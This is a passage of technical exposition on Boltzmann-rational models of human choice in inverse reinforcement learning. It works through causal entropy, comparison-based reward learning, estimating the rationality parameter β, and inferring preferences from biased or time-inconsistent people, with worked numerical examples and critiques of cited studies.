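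The same model can predict a driver's destination. It multiplies the prior probability of each destination by a measure of how well the route so far fits an efficient trip there. *Navigate Like a Cabbie*, a companion paper by Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), uses the taxi data to predict a driver's next turn, route and destination.

These tests measure how well the model predicts routes, and they don't establish that the penalties it learned reflect what the drivers cared about. The model adds a penalty of 1.4 seconds for every road segment, which counts against routes made up of many short roads. Drivers may find such routes tiresome or wrongly believe the routes are slow, and the penalty would improve the predictions equally in either case.

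### When the outcome is partly luck

The taxi study assumes that the result of each turn is certain. When results are random, the 2008 trajectory model gives lucky outcomes too much influence, because it multiplies each path's exponentiated reward by the probability of the chance events along the way.

Suppose the back road always takes 30 minutes, while a route over a drawbridge takes 20 minutes if the bridge is down and 50 if it is up, with each equally likely. The bridge route takes 35 minutes on average. Suppose also that each ten minutes of travel lowers the reward by 1, and that β = 1. The weight of the back road is exp(−3) ≈ 0.050. The weight of the bridge route is the average of exp(−2) and exp(−5), about 0.071, nearly all of it from the case where the bridge is down. The trajectory version therefore predicts that the commuter will choose the bridge 59% of the time, even though it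 is slower on average.

Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010), in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, trace the problem to what the agent can know. The earlier model in effect lets the agent choose the outcome it wants and pay a penalty for how improbable that outcome is. Their replacement measures the entropy of each action given only what the agent has seen so far. The solution uses the soft value from Pitis's axioms, V = (1/β) log Σ exp(βQ), computed backwards from the end of the task:

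Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + (average of V over the possible next states)

The probability of action a in state s is exp(β(Q(s, a) − V(s))). Ziebart and colleagues set β to 1. They take an ordinary average over chance events and apply the exponential only to the agent's own choices. In the drawbridge example, taking the bridge has a value of −3.5 and the alternative has a value of −3, so the commuter takes the bridge 38% of the time.

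The causal version agrees with the trajectory version at the junction with four equally good routes. If each route is worth 0, the point where the back road splits in three has a soft value of log 3, or about 1.1, so the odds of taking the back road are 3 to 1. Replacing the soft value with the value of the best action gives the Q* version.

| Version | Back road, with three equally good routes against one | Drawbridge, slower on average |
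|---|---|---|
| Q* | 50% | 38% |
| Trajectory | 75% | 59% |
| Causal | 75% | 38% |

The choice of version affects what an observer infers. Suppose a commuter behaves as the causal version predicts and crosses the bridge 38% of the time. The trajectory version predicts 59%, so an observer using it will infer a dislike of the bridge that the commuter does not have, equivalent to about eight and a half minutes of driving.

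In simulations of three agents chasing and avoiding one another on a small grid, the causal version consistently predicted behaviour better than the earlier approach. Ziebart and colleagues also trained a controller on five imperfect demonstrations of a simulated helicopter trying to hover. The controller always did at least as well as the demonstrations, and often better, when scored by the true cost function, which the learner was not given. Maximum-margin planning did badly because no cost function made the flawed flights optimal. The imperfections were random noise added to an optimal controller, which is much easier to correct for than a systematic error such as a pilot's bad habit.

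### How people read each other's goals

The candy rankings that Jern and colleagues collected concerned single choices, whereas Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum had earlier studied whole paths in *Action understanding as inverse planning* (2009). They proposed that observers infer a person's goal by assuming that the person plans roughly rationally, with Boltzmann noise on each action.

In their first experiment, 16 people watched a dot, described in the instructions as an intelligent alien, move through a simple maze containing three lettered goals. The animation paused at various points so that participants could rate how likely each goal was. Some mazes had a wall with a gap in it. If the dot went around the wall, participants thought it less likely to be heading for a goal straight through the gap, because they took account of a path it could have chosen but did not.

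Baker and colleagues compared these ratings with four models. The first assumed a single fixed goal, the second let the goal change along the way, the third allowed a stop on the way to the final goal, and the fourth was a simple heuristic based only on the most recent movement. In the second experiment, another 16 people saw longer paths and judged what the goal had been at an earlier point. In the third, 23 people saw complete paths and predicted how the same alien would travel from a new starting place.

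| Model | Goal now | Goal earlier | Future path |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| Goal can change | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| Stop on the way | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| Latest movement only | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

The figures are correlations with people's average judgements. The best are very high, but no single model did best in every experiment, and in the first the heuristic was almost as good as the winning model. Their predictions differed mainly on trials where the latest movement was ambiguous but the earlier path was not. In each experiment, the model that matched people's judgements best also best explained the movements they saw. Baker and colleagues therefore hypothesise that people may adjust the kinds of goal they consider to fit the behaviour they see.

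The fixed-goal model can explain a detour only as noise. Its best fit in the first experiment had β = 0.5, compared with β = 2 for the model with changing goals. An observer who considers too few goals will therefore judge a purposeful person to be careless. Similarly, someone who hadn't thought of the weather might misread the canteen customer's choice of burgers.

*Help or Hinder* (Ullman, Baker and colleagues, 2009) extended the approach to social goals, such as helping or obstructing another agent. In this research, Baker and colleagues designed the dot's paths themselves, so the results show that people interpret behaviour roughly as a Boltzmann model would, at least in mazes, but not that people behave that way. Human observers could also share the model's mistakes.

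### Comparisons and the Bradley-Terry formula

Demonstrations are only one source of evidence about what someone wants. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, argue that many kinds of feedback are Boltzmann choices once an observer specifies the choice set, which may be only implicit, and a rule that translates each option into robot behaviour, which they call a grounding function. The translation is necessary because a reward function can score a robot's path but not a push or a spoken sentence.

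Comparisons are the simplest case. A person sees two robot paths, or two answers from a language model, and picks the better one. The choice set has two members, with rewards r₁ and r₂, and the Boltzmann rule gives

P(1 preferred to 2) = exp(βr₁) / (exp(βr₁) + exp(βr₂))

Dividing the top and bottom by exp(βr₁) leaves

P(1 preferred to 2) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(r₁ − r₂)))

This is the Bradley-Terry formula, after the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who published a method for analysing paired comparisons in 1952.

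In preference-based training, the reward function is usually a neural network, and training adjusts it to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Each comparison pushes the network to widen the gap between the rewards of the chosen and rejected options. The strength of this push is β × (1 − P), where P is the probability the network gives to the person's choice. With β = 1, the strength is only 0.02 for a choice given a probability of 98%, but 0.73 for one given 27%. Choices that the network treats as unlikely therefore influence training most. This is helpful if they reveal a preference the network had missed, but a slip by the person has just as much influence if the network gives it the same low probability.

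As β approaches infinity, each comparison becomes a strict requirement that the chosen option have at least as high a reward as the other. When reward is a weighted sum of features, each comparison then divides the space of possible weights in two and rules out one side. According to Jeon and colleagues, most earlier methods that recovered a reward from comparisons used this strict form with various penalties for violations. Without such penalties, a few contradictory answers can rule out every informative reward, just as a single choice of a burger ruled out a preference for salad.

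### Corrections, the off switch and other signals

When someone pushes a moving robot arm, Jeon and colleagues take the choice set to be all the pushes the person could have given. To turn a push into a path, the robot smoothly bends its original path to pass through the new position, keeping the same start and end. It then treats the bent path as the person's choice among the paths that the possible pushes would produce. Since all these paths end in the same place, a correction doesn't show whether the destination was right.

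Switching a robot off is also a choice, even though it looks like a very sparse signal, because the person could have done nothing. Switching it off corresponds to a path on which the robot stays where it is for the remaining time, and doing nothing corresponds to the path it was about to follow.

Suppose a cleaning robot is about to cross a rug. There is a 50% chance that the owner would hate this plan, making it worth −4, and a 50% chance that the owner wouldn't mind, making it worth 1. Stopping is worth 0, and β = 1. An owner who hates the plan would switch the robot off 98% of the time, and one who doesn't mind would do so 27% of the time. If the owner switches the robot off, the probability that the owner hates the plan rises from 50% to 78%. If the owner is watching and does nothing, that probability falls to about 2%, so in this case doing nothing reveals more about the owner's preference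 than switching the robot off.

Applying the rule can change what feedback appears to mean. A robot that never moves would obey the instruction "do not go into the water". But a person who wanted the robot to stay still would probably have said so, and a robot that considers what else the person might have said can infer that they probably don't want that. Jeon and colleagues interpret punishment as a choice of the path the person expected over the one the robot took, because studies they cite found that people reward and punish a robot according to how its performance compares with their expectations.

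Even the state of a room can count as a choice. If an unworn carpet lies between the door and the kitchen, the people who live there have presumably been walking around it.

These interpretations all depend on the observer's guess about the choice set, and Jeon and colleagues warn that a wrong guess may make the inferred reward worse. Their paper mainly provides a common language for existing methods, and its experiments use simulated people.

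Using the same rule for every type of feedback makes it easy to combine evidence. If each piece of feedback depends only on the reward, a robot can multiply the likelihoods, with a separate β for each type of feedback. It can also calculate which type would be most informative to ask for next. In the simulations, demonstrations were the best choice early on, when the robot knew little about the reward, and comparisons became better later for fine-tuning.

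Multiplying the likelihoods leaves out the information in a person's choice of which type of feedback to give. If an owner could have nudged the robot around the rug but switched it off instead, that suggests no nudge would have been good enough. Jeon and colleagues call the choice of feedback type a meta-choice and model it as another Boltzmann choice, with its own β for how well people make it.

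## Estimating how noisy a person is

An observer who wants to learn a person's preferences from their choices has to decide how noisy the person is, but can't determine this from the choices alone. In the canteen, a value gap of 1 with β = 1 and a value gap of 10 with β = 0.1 both lead the person to pick the salad 73% of the time. Observing more lunches or different sets of options doesn't resolve the ambiguity, because the Boltzmann rule depends only on β × reward.

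The von Neumann and Morgenstern axioms that Pitis starts from don't fix a unit of value either. They determine a person's values only up to a choice of zero and unit, much as Celsius and Fahrenheit describe the same temperatures. β therefore has a unit too, and β = 0.1 per minute of travel describes the same commuting behavior as β = 6 per hour.

### What a fixed reward scale makes possible

A robot that only has to act on an inferred reward can often ignore the ambiguity between noise and reward scale, because multiplying every reward by the same positive number doesn't change which policy is best. The scale matters when the robot has to weigh the person's lunch preferences against something outside the data, such as another person's wishes, or when someone wants to know how reliably the person chooses.

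Suppose Ana picks the healthier of two meals 88% of the time and Ben picks it 73% of the time. If the healthier meal is worth 1 more to both of them, Ana has β = 2, Ben has β = 1, and an observer should trust Ana's choices more. If both have β = 1, they are equally careful and Ana cares twice as much about the difference between the meals. The same ambiguity arises when one person does two tasks, since somebody who chooses flats more reliably than lunches may be taking more care over flats or may have more at stake. To compare β across people or tasks, an observer needs a common scale, such as points or money.

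An observer can always impose a scale, for instance by giving everyone's worst option a value of 0 and their best a value of 1. But this assumes that everyone cares equally about the difference between their best and worst options. Someone who doesn't mind what they eat will choose more or less at random, and on this scale the only way to account for those choices is a β near zero. The observer would then mistake the person's indifference for incompetence at choosing what they prefer.

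### Leaving β at 1

Most researchers have not estimated β. In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) write that earlier work often omits the parameter, which amounts to setting it to 1, or uses one fixed value for every type of feedback. Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026) note in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that most Bayesian methods still require the designer to specify β.

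Setting β = 1 by default is harmless if the model allows rewards of any size, because a neural network trained this way learns the person's reward multiplied by their actual β. But if the designer also limits rewards so that no two options can differ by more than 1, β = 1 implies that nobody picks the better of two options more than about 73% of the time.

Money has the same effect. *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* (Landolt, Maddux and colleagues, 2026) considers a grid operator that pays households to shift their electricity use and learns each household's costs from its choices between pairs of options. The main analysis assumes that β is known and sets it to 1. If a household's β is actually 0.5 per euro, the operator will estimate its costs at half their true size, so an inconvenience worth 4 euros will look like one worth 2. Landolt and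 colleagues suggest that less reliable people could compensate by thinking for longer, but accept that this may be difficult in practice.

### Fitting β when the reward is known

The most direct way to measure β is to tell people what to aim for and see how well they do. Suppose an experimenter announces that a salad earns 2 points, soup earns 1 and a burger earns nothing, and then records a series of choices. The logarithm of the probability of one choice is

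β × r(chosen) − log Σ exp(βr(b))

The best estimate of β is the value that makes the sum of these terms as large as possible. As β increases, each term changes at a rate of

r(chosen) − Σ P(b) r(b)

which is the reward the person got minus the reward a Boltzmann chooser would get on average. At the maximum these differences add up to zero. The estimate is therefore the β at which a Boltzmann chooser would earn the same average as the person did. There is only one such value, because a Boltzmann chooser's average always rises with β.

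In the example, an average of 1.58 points gives β = 1. Random choice would average 1 point, so that average gives β = 0. A person who always takes the salad has no finite β, and one who averages less than 1 point has a negative β, which would mean they favour worse options.

For two options, the estimate of β is the log odds of a correct choice, divided by the gap in value between the options. With a gap of 1, 73 correct choices out of 100 give β = 0.99, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.55 to 1.4. With 15 correct choices out of 20, the estimate is 1.1, with an interval of about 0.1 to 2.1. A person may well make no mistakes on a short run of easy questions, which makes the estimate infinite, so a prior on β is useful.

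Ghosal and colleagues used this estimator with 20 pieces of feedback from each simulated person, five for each of four announced rewards, and report mean errors of only 0.05 to 0.06 in β. They concede that the method assumes an experimenter can get someone to adopt a reward the experimenter has chosen. It also assumes that people pursue announced rewards about as reliably as they pursue their own aims, which a calibration task cannot test. As an alternative, they mention fitting β to ordinary behaviour by averaging over the rewards the person might have, but this again requires an assumption about the scale of those rewards.

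### Estimating β and the reward together

If several people have the same values, we can compare their choices to estimate how reliable each person is relative to the others. Yamagata and colleagues (2024), in *Relatively Rational*, use this to estimate people's reliability and the value of the options at the same time, without calibration data. The logarithm of a person's odds of choosing the better option is β times the gap in value between the two options. This is 2 for Ana and 1 for Ben. If the gap is the same for both, it cancels when we divide 2 by 1, so Ana's β is twice Ben's however large the gap is.

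Only the ratio of the two β values can be estimated from the choices, because doubling both and halving the gap in value between the options would produce the same choices. The observer therefore still has to fix one number, for example by setting Ben's β to 1. The method also depends on people sharing the same values. If Ben cares less about healthy food, the method will count his weaker preference as unreliability. Yamagata and colleagues report that their method outperformed the assumption of equal reliability in tests where artificial agents used the learned values as rewards.

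Using a single average β for everyone does not solve the problem. Suppose half of a group chooses at random and the other half has β = 2. When the options differ by 1, the group picks the better one 69% of the time, which corresponds to β = 0.8. That value predicts 92% when the options differ by 3, but half the group is still guessing, so the group manages only 75%, and no single β fits both the 69% and the 75%.

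Economists face a similar problem when they infer one person's preferences from choices over a series of gambles. Liu (2026), in *Eliciting Von Neumann–Morgenstern utility from discrete choices with response error*, jointly estimates a person's utility function and the spread of their Gumbel noise, which is proportional to 1/β. The method narrows down the possible utility functions using what the researcher already knows about the person's attitude to risk.

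### A different β for each teacher

Barnett, Freedman and colleagues (2023), in *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers*, show that an observer who knows each person's β can often learn more by asking someone less reliable. A person with β = 10 picks the better of two options practically every time, whether the gap in value is 1 or 2. A person with β = 2 picks it 88% of the time when the gap is 1 and 98% when it is 2, so how often they make mistakes indicates how large the gap is.

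Barnett and colleagues simulated 21 teachers, with values of β from 0 to 4, who compared restaurants by cleanliness, spiciness and whether they catered for vegans. At each of 100 steps, the program queried the teacher whose answer was expected to be most informative. It began with reliable teachers, whose answers quickly showed which features were good or bad, then moved to noisier ones to learn how much each feature mattered. This worked better than always querying the most reliable teacher, choosing one at random or using only teachers with β = 1.

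The result depends on the program being given every teacher's β in advance. The same 88% could come from a gap of 1 with β = 2 or a gap of 2 with β = 1, so an error in β causes an error in the estimated size of the preference. Barnett and colleagues list the assumption that β is known as a limitation. Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues call it unrealistic in a later paper, *Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning* (2023), and include a procedure for estimating β from preference data. Their system also has to decide when asking is worth the cost, since expert teachers may charge more than careless ones.

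Payments offer another way to fit a separate β to each person. Landolt and colleagues outline a procedure with three steps:

1. Ask a household to choose between different changes to its electricity use. The answers give its costs multiplied by β.
2. Offer the same change twice with different payments. Since the inconvenience is identical, the probability of taking the larger payment depends only on β × the difference in money.
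3. Estimate β from these choices and divide the costs from the first step by it.

The result is in euros, which fixes the scale. The remaining error provably shrinks as the number of questions grows, though it is larger for people with a low β.

The second step is probably too easy for real households. Almost everyone will take an extra euro for the same inconvenience, but they may struggle to compare an evening without heating to a day without laundry. The salad with a free bread roll raised the same problem. If a household takes the extra euro 99% of the time, its estimated β is 4.6. If its β is only 1 when it compares different inconveniences, the procedure will estimate its costs at about a fifth of their true size. Landolt and colleagues note that the operator could in principle vary the payments on two different changes instead, but they chose identical ones to simplify the analysis.

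### Updating β during an interaction

A robot moving among people may not have time for a calibration task, but it can revise its estimate of β as it watches them. It starts with a few candidate values and uses Bayes's rule to update their probabilities after each action. Suppose it believes that someone is walking to a door, that a step towards the door is worth 1 more than a step away, and that β is equally likely to be 2 or 0.1. The robot then assigns a 70% probability to the next step being towards the door.

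A step away from the door has a probability of 12% if β = 2 and 47.5% if β = 0.1, so it shifts the odds by about 4 to 1 in favour of the lower value. After two such steps the odds are 16 to 1, and the robot estimates only a 55% chance that the next step will be towards the door. It can then allow for movement in either direction and keep a greater distance. The estimate of β rises more slowly than it fell, because a step towards the door favours the higher value by only 1.7 to 1, and it takes six of them to cancel the two steps away.

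Like a calibration task, this updating works only if the robot is right about the person's goal. The robot can measure how reliably the person is walking to the door only if the person is in fact going there.

### Why overestimating β is the worse mistake

Suppose a person slips and picks the worse of two meals whose values differ by 1. If the observer assumes β = 1, this choice favors a reward that swaps the two meals' values over the true reward by e to 1, or about 2.7 to 1. If the observer assumes β = 10, the ratio is about 22,000 to 1.

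A correct choice is equally strong evidence in the other direction. If these were the only two possible rewards, an observer who assumed too high a β would be overconfident but would still favor the reward that fits most of the choices. The errors are worse when another reward can explain the mistake.

For example, a person might make five choices, each between two meals that cost the same. The true reward values the healthier meal in each pair at 1 more than the other, and the person picks it four times out of five. A rival hypothesis is that the person cares only about price, which would make them indifferent every time and give each choice a probability of 50%.

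| Assumed β | Odds after five choices |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.2 to 1 for the true reward |
| 1 | 2.5 to 1 for the true reward |
| 10 | 690 to 1 for the rival |

Each correct choice can favour the true reward over indifference by at most 2 to 1, since the true reward can raise that choice's probability only from 50% to 100%, but there is no limit to how strongly a mistake can count against it. With a high β, the observer therefore favours whichever reward makes the mistakes most probable, even if it explains none of the other choices.

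The main effect of assuming too low a β is that the observer needs more data. If the person chooses correctly four times out of five, an observer who assumes β = 1 needs about 26 choices to reach odds of 100 to 1 for the true reward, while one who assumes β = 0.1 needs about 160.

Ghosal and colleagues support this asymmetry with three propositions. The first is that if a person never makes mistakes, the true reward is among the most likely explanations of their choice, whatever β the observer assumes. This is not true in general, and the proof leaves out the denominator of the Boltzmann rule, as does the formula in Ramachandran and Amir's paper. If someone values the salad 1 more than the burger and always picks it, an observer who assumes a β of 1 will find a gap of 3 more likely than the true gap of 1, because a gap of 3 gives each choice a probability of 95% instead of 73%. A weaker claim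 is true and is enough for the argument. When a person picks the best of n options, the true reward gives that choice a probability of at least 1/n at any β, so a correct choice never counts heavily against the true reward.

The second proposition is that the robot becomes more confident as the assumed β rises. At β = 0, choices carry no information and the robot keeps its prior. As β approaches infinity, the robot rules out every reward under which the observed choice was not the best. The proof covers only these two extremes, and confidence need not rise steadily between them. The third proposition is that the probability of a mistaken choice under the true reward is at most exp(−β × loss), where the loss is the value the person gave up. This bound falls exponentially as the assumed β rises, which is the main reason for the asymmetry.

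### Tests on simulated people

Ghosal and colleagues tested the effect of β in a 10-by-10 grid of coloured tiles with a goal in one corner. A reward gives each of the four colours a value, and the squares of the four values always add up to 1. This fixes the scale of the reward, so assuming β = 1 affects which reward the program infers. The program received five demonstrations, five comparisons or five stops from a simulated person. In a stop, the person chose the step at which a planned path should end.

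They measured regret on a scale where 0 means a robot acting on the inferred reward does as well as one that knows the true reward, and 1 means it does no better than one acting at random. When the simulated people were very noisy, fitting β gave much lower regret than assuming β = 1, and did about as well as using the correct value. When the people were less noisy than β = 1 implies, assuming β = 1 raised regret only a little.

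It did, however, increase the error in the inferred reward values, so the robot chose good paths but estimated less accurately how much the person cared about each colour. Underestimating β is therefore safer for a robot that only has to act in the same environment than for an observer who wants to know how strong someone's preferences are.

Bajgar and colleagues found a similar asymmetry with a different IRL method. They simulated experts at four levels of β, from random to nearly optimal, and ran the method on each expert with each of the four values as the assumed β, repeating the test 30 times with 1, 7 and 15 demonstrations. With few demonstrations, the method worked best when the assumed β was too low, which treats the expert as noisier than it was. The correct β became more useful as the number of demonstrations grew, but slightly underestimating β was still generally better than overestimating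 it. They measured how much probability the learner gave to the optimal action compared with the expert, so these results concern predictions of behaviour more than the accuracy of the reward. The results also concern small samples, whereas Skalse and Abate analyse wrong models of the demonstrator with unlimited data.

### Fitting β to people with systematic biases

Ghosal and colleagues also simulated people with systematic biases by changing the equations those people used to plan. Short-sighted people gave too little weight to later rewards, others attended mainly to the most intense reward on a path, and optimists overrated the chance of good outcomes. Each simulated person followed the Boltzmann rule with β = 1 but applied it to distorted values, so no β describes such a person exactly.

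For demonstrations, fitting β reduced regret for the first two biases and made no real difference for optimism. When a person had both of the first two biases, average regret was 0.37 with β = 1, 0.11 with a fitted β and 0.05 with a correct model of the biases. The last two figures are too close to distinguish, given standard errors of 0.08 and 0.10, but in many other cases the correct model did much better than a fitted β. The benefit of fitting β also varied by type of feedback. For short-sighted people, it was substantial with comparisons but only slight with stops.

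A fitted β helps here because it makes the observer trust the choices less, although it doesn't correct the direction of the errors. Additional tests support this explanation. When Ghosal and colleagues lowered the default β from 1 to 0.5, the results for short-sighted people came closer to those with the fitted β, and when they raised it to 5, the results got worse.

Optimism was harder partly because the best β changed from one reward to another, so a value from the calibration tasks did not carry over. In the most extreme cases, no combination of reward and β predicted the optimist's behaviour well. For extremely short-sighted people, the fitted β was stable and the Boltzmann model predicted behaviour closely, but the program still couldn't recover the reward because nearly all the candidate rewards predicted the behaviour equally well.

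### Whether to ask for a demonstration or a comparison

The value of β also affects which type of feedback a robot should ask for. Simulations by Jeon and colleagues favoured starting with demonstrations, but Ghosal and colleagues found that, even if β is the same for every type of feedback, demonstrations were more informative when β was high and comparisons when it was low.

A demonstration lets the person choose among all possible paths, so a reliable person can pick one that reveals a great deal. A very noisy person is likely to take one of the many paths that reveal little. In a comparison, the robot can leave out those paths and offer two that differ sharply. However, the robot has to guess which difference is worth asking about, and the person may not care about it.

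In practice, β is likely to differ between types of feedback. Ghosal and colleagues simulated a person with β = 0.1 for demonstrations, 1 for stops and 10 for comparisons. The robot could use either the correct values or a default of 1 when choosing what to ask, and again when interpreting the answer. The correct values helped most with choosing, because a robot that used β = 1 for every type underestimated how reliable the person's comparisons were. In another test, the default was 10 and the true values were all 1 or less. The correct values then mattered more for interpreting the answers, because the default gave too much weight to the person's mistakes.

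### Seven people on a coloured grid

To test the method on real behaviour, Ghosal and colleagues recruited seven people aged 21 to 58. Each person saw five rewards in turn, displayed as points per colour, and gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each. The researchers deliberately made the demonstrations difficult. Participants steered with the arrow keys at six steps a second, and the marker kept moving in the same direction if they pressed nothing. For comparisons, they had unlimited time and could see how many steps each path spent on each colour.

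The researchers fitted each person's β to the data from four rewards and then tried to infer the fifth, repeating this for each reward. This produced 35 trials. A fitted β gave lower regret than β = 1 for demonstrations (p = 0.02). The difference was not significant for comparisons (p = 0.34), because people made few mistakes. The advantage was clearest when the robot could choose between the two types of question (p = 0.0001).

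These p-values probably overstate the evidence, because the 35 trials came from only seven people and were not independent. The awkward controls also made the default unlikely to be right for demonstrations. The study still shows that the same person can need very different values of β for the same reward, depending on how they have to express it. β describes a person using a particular interface under particular conditions, so a value from one setting may not apply in another.

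Participants were also working towards points that the researchers had assigned, so the observer's list of possible rewards was certain to contain the right one. When people act on their own values, the list might not include them.

### When a low β means that something is missing

Suppose an observer thinks a canteen customer cares only about health and values the healthier of two meals by 1 more than the other. In fact the customer also loves spicy food, which adds 3 to the value of a meal, and has β = 1. Each day one meal is spicy and one is not, and the healthier meal is the spicy one half the time. On those days the healthier meal is worth 4 more to the customer, who picks it 98% of the time. On the other days it is worth 2 less, and the customer picks it 12% of the time.

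Overall, the customer picks the healthier meal 55% of the time, so the observer estimates β at 0.2. This suggests someone who chooses almost at random, but the customer's true β is five times as high. The estimate is too low because the model leaves out a strong preference. β was also underestimated in the maze experiments by Baker and colleagues when the model allowed the dot only one fixed goal. The person who walked away from the door may also have been heading for a different door.

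If the observer accepts the low β, it will learn very little from the customer's choices. This is cautious, but it discards the evidence that would reveal the missing preference. The observer would do better to look for a pattern in the apparent mistakes, nearly all of which happen on days when the healthier meal is bland.

Offering the same pair of meals twice would also help. Someone who had β = 0.2 and cared only about health would choose differently the second time about half the time, whereas this customer would do so about 12% of the time. But consistency only shows that the choices are not random. The customer would be just as consistent if they chose spicy food because they falsely believed it was healthier.

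*Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) describes earlier robots that estimate how well each reward they can represent explains a person's input, and flag the input if none explains it. The paper itself addresses a related problem, where the robot has the right feature on its list but the person neglected it. Someone teaching a robot to carry coffee might keep the mug away from a laptop but forget to keep it away from people. Merker and colleagues model this by giving each feature its own β, which is zero if the person ignored that feature.

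The original ambiguity then returns for every feature, since choices depend only on the product of the feature's β and its weight in the reward. A person who forgot about the distance to other people behaves exactly like one who does not care about it. Merker and colleagues use statistical patterns in the demonstrations to find features that the person did not control well, and a language model to judge which features are irrelevant to the task. The robot treats a poorly controlled but relevant feature as neglected. This is often sensible, but it relies on a judgement from outside the demonstrations about what people care about when they carry coffee.

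The robot then discards what it had inferred about the neglected features and asks the person to compare paths that differ in those features, explaining what to focus on. In simulations, starting from this corrected belief improved on the standard method by up to 30.8% when the robot could ask only a few questions. In a user study, both the corrected belief and the explanations significantly improved the inferred reward. The explanations work only to the extent that people follow them, because the robot assumes that a person told to "focus on the distance to people" ignores every other difference between the two paths.

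## Repeated mistakes that are read as preferences

Suppose a commuter can walk to work by route A or route B, and B has a utility 1 higher. With β = 2, the Boltzmann rule gives a 12% chance of taking A each morning. Roadworks blocked B when the commuter started the job, and the commuter has never reconsidered, so they take A four mornings in a row.

An observer who doesn't know the reward compares the true one with a rival that makes A better by 1. The chance of taking A is 88% under the rival and 12% under the true reward, so each morning's choice of A multiplies the odds in the rival's favour by e², or about 7.4. After four mornings the odds are e⁸, or about 3,000 to 1, in favour of the wrong reward. After ten they are nearly 500 million to 1.

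Multiplying in this way is correct if the commuter decides afresh each morning, so that a mistake on Monday does not affect Tuesday's choice. With β = 2, such a commuter takes B about 88 mornings in 100, so a long record points to the right reward. But the commuter in this example decided once and then repeated the decision. If the observer had counted one decision instead of four, the odds would be only 7.4 to 1. Because the observer counts each repetition as a new decision, a longer record of the same habit makes the observer more confident in the wrong reward.

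In *Exploring Hierarchy-Aware Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Cundy and Filan (2018) produced this effect with a simulated taxi driver on a five-by-five grid. The driver loses a point for each move, except onto a few squares without a penalty, perhaps because the driver likes those streets. The observer has to work out which squares these are. The driver relies partly on ready-made skills, such as driving to a familiar square near a landmark and continuing from there, even when a more direct route exists. A standard Boltzmann model, which assumes that the driver weighs every move separately, gave the true reward less and less probability over five trips. A model that included the skills kept giving it a high probability. Even with only a list of skills the driver might have, this model gave the true reward a probability of 0.55, compared with less than 0.03 for the standard model.

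The simulated driver planned exactly as the richer model assumed, so the test favored that model. Cundy and Filan also tested the models on records of people playing Wikispeedia, a game in which players click links to get from one Wikipedia article to another. The task was to distinguish a player's target from a random article equally far away. Adding skills for reaching well-known pages raised accuracy from 62% to 66%, but an older method with hand-built features still did better.

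### Temptation and false beliefs

In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015) studied two other sources of recurring error: false beliefs and time inconsistency (making plans and later abandoning them). They give the example of someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit. A model could predict this person's behaviour very well and still be wrong about what they value.

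Evans and colleagues represent time inconsistency with hyperbolic discounting, which multiplies a reward d steps away by 1/(1 + kd), where k sets how strongly the person discounts. With k = 1 and steps of a day, $100 now beats $110 tomorrow, by 100 to 55. But $110 in 31 days beats $100 in 30 days, by 3.44 to 3.23. When the thirtieth day comes, the person changes their mind and takes the $100. The ordinary discount factor γ can't produce this reversal, because it shrinks both rewards by the same proportion for each day of waiting.

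In their main example, Alice sets out for a vegetarian cafe but goes into a donut shop on the way. Suppose the donuts are worth 10 on arrival and −6 a step later, and the cafe is worth 5 at both times. At the start, four steps from the donut shop and six from the cafe, Alice values the cafe at 1.34 and the donuts at 1.00. One step from the donut shop, she values the donuts at 3 and the cafe at 2.25, so she stops for donuts, even though they are worth only 4 in total and the cafe 10.

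Evans and colleagues call Alice a Naive agent because she doesn't foresee her change of mind. Beth, a Sophisticated agent with similar preferences, knows she would give in and takes a longer route that avoids the shop.

Alice stops at a donut shop on the way to the cafe, although an identical shop is nearer to her starting point. If she wanted donuts, she should have gone to the nearer shop, and if she wanted the cafe, she should have kept walking. A Boltzmann model without time inconsistency can therefore explain her route only by assuming a lot of noise. A model that includes time inconsistency can also infer that Alice is Naive, and that she prefers the cafe but not by enough to resist the donuts.

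False beliefs can also explain a person's choices. If a noodle shop on Beth's route is closed, she may have taken that route to avoid temptation, or she may have wanted noodles and not known the shop was closed. The model assigns a probability to each combination of values, beliefs, discounting and noise. It still uses the Boltzmann rule for the final choice, but applies it to values distorted by the person's biases.

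The two models differ most clearly on an agent who eats donuts on two trips and goes to the cafe on a third. The model without time inconsistency infers a preference for donuts and treats the cafe trip as noise, so its predictions are vague. The model with time inconsistency gives a 59% probability that the agent prefers the cafe, and this rises if the prior probability of very noisy behaviour is lower.

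### Comparing the model with human judges

Evans and colleagues tested whether people make these inferences. In one experiment, 120 participants first saw two trips that suggested a preference for the cafe, and then saw either Alice's route or Beth's. They rated giving in to temptation as the best explanation for Alice's route and avoiding temptation as the best explanation for Beth's, above others such as a wish for variety or a long walk.

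In another experiment, 71 people saw one of the routes without the earlier trips and wrote their own explanations. They mentioned false beliefs and simple preferences more often than temptation. The model ranked the explanations similarly, because a Naive or Sophisticated agent takes these routes only if the restaurants' values fall within a narrow range. People favoured temptation as an explanation only when they already had evidence of what the agent liked.

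Fifty people saw the three trips, and 54% inferred a preference for the cafe. Evans and colleagues describe this as a majority that agrees with the model, but the evidence is weak. An even split is already within their reported margin of error of 7 percentage points, and with 50 people a 95% margin should be closer to 14 points. The result does count against the idea that people take the most frequent choice to be the preferred one, since nearly everyone would then have inferred a preference for donuts.

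The agents were also imaginary, so there were no real preferences to check anyone's answers against. The experiments show that the richer model's inferences are somewhat like people's, but people can misread each other. Evans and colleagues call for a better standard than human judgement.

### Biases as changes to the planning equation

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, set up a more systematic comparison of biases. They start from the Bellman equation, which describes someone who plans perfectly:

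V(s) = max over a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) × [R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)]

Here P(s′ | s, a) is the chance that action a leads to state s′, and the sum is the action's Q-value. Changing one part of the equation at a time produces different biases.

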